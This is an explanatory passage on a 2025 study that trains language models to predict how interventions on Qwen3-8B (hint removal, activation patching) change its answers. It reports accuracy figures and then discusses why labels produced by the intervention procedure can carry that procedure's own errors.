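Some researchers now use the results of perturbation as ground truth for training. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes language models to predict the results of interventions on a target model, Qwen3-8B.

In one task, the target answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a line such as "Hint: B". The explainer had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. In the other, the researchers patched activations from a sentence about one subject into a sentence about another, and the explainer had to predict the new output. They balanced the examples so that the output changed in about half of them. An exact match requires both parts of the prediction to be right.

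| Explainer | Removing the hint, exact match | Activation patching, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Qwen3-8B learned to predict interventions on itself better than Llama-3.1-8B did. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings.

The explainer is trained to reproduce the intervention procedure's results, so a perfect explainer would also reproduce the procedure's mistakes. This is less of a concern for the hint task than for the patching task, because a question without its hint is still an ordinary question. In the patching task, Li and colleagues averaged the other sentence's activations over a block of layers and inserted that average into every layer of the block. An ordinary run is unlikely to produce the resulting state,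 so an explainer trained on these results learns how the model responds to an unusual state.

The explainer would also learn errors caused by redundancy. If a prompt contained the same hint twice, removing one copy might leave the answer unchanged, and the explainer would learn to report that the hint had no effect. The labels record only the most likely answer, so if removing a hint cut the probability of B from 0.9 to 0.55, the label would still be "unchanged".

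Accuracy on new examples can't reveal such errors, because the same procedure labels the test set. Random errors are less of a problem, since training can average some of them out. A third task was to describe sparse autoencoder features. The trained explainers' descriptions predicted a feature's activity slightly better than the reference labels did (a score of 45.1 against 43.3), which Li and colleagues attribute to noise in the labels. They advise checking such explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. For the hint task, that could mean removing every copy of the hint and recording the full change in the answer's probability.
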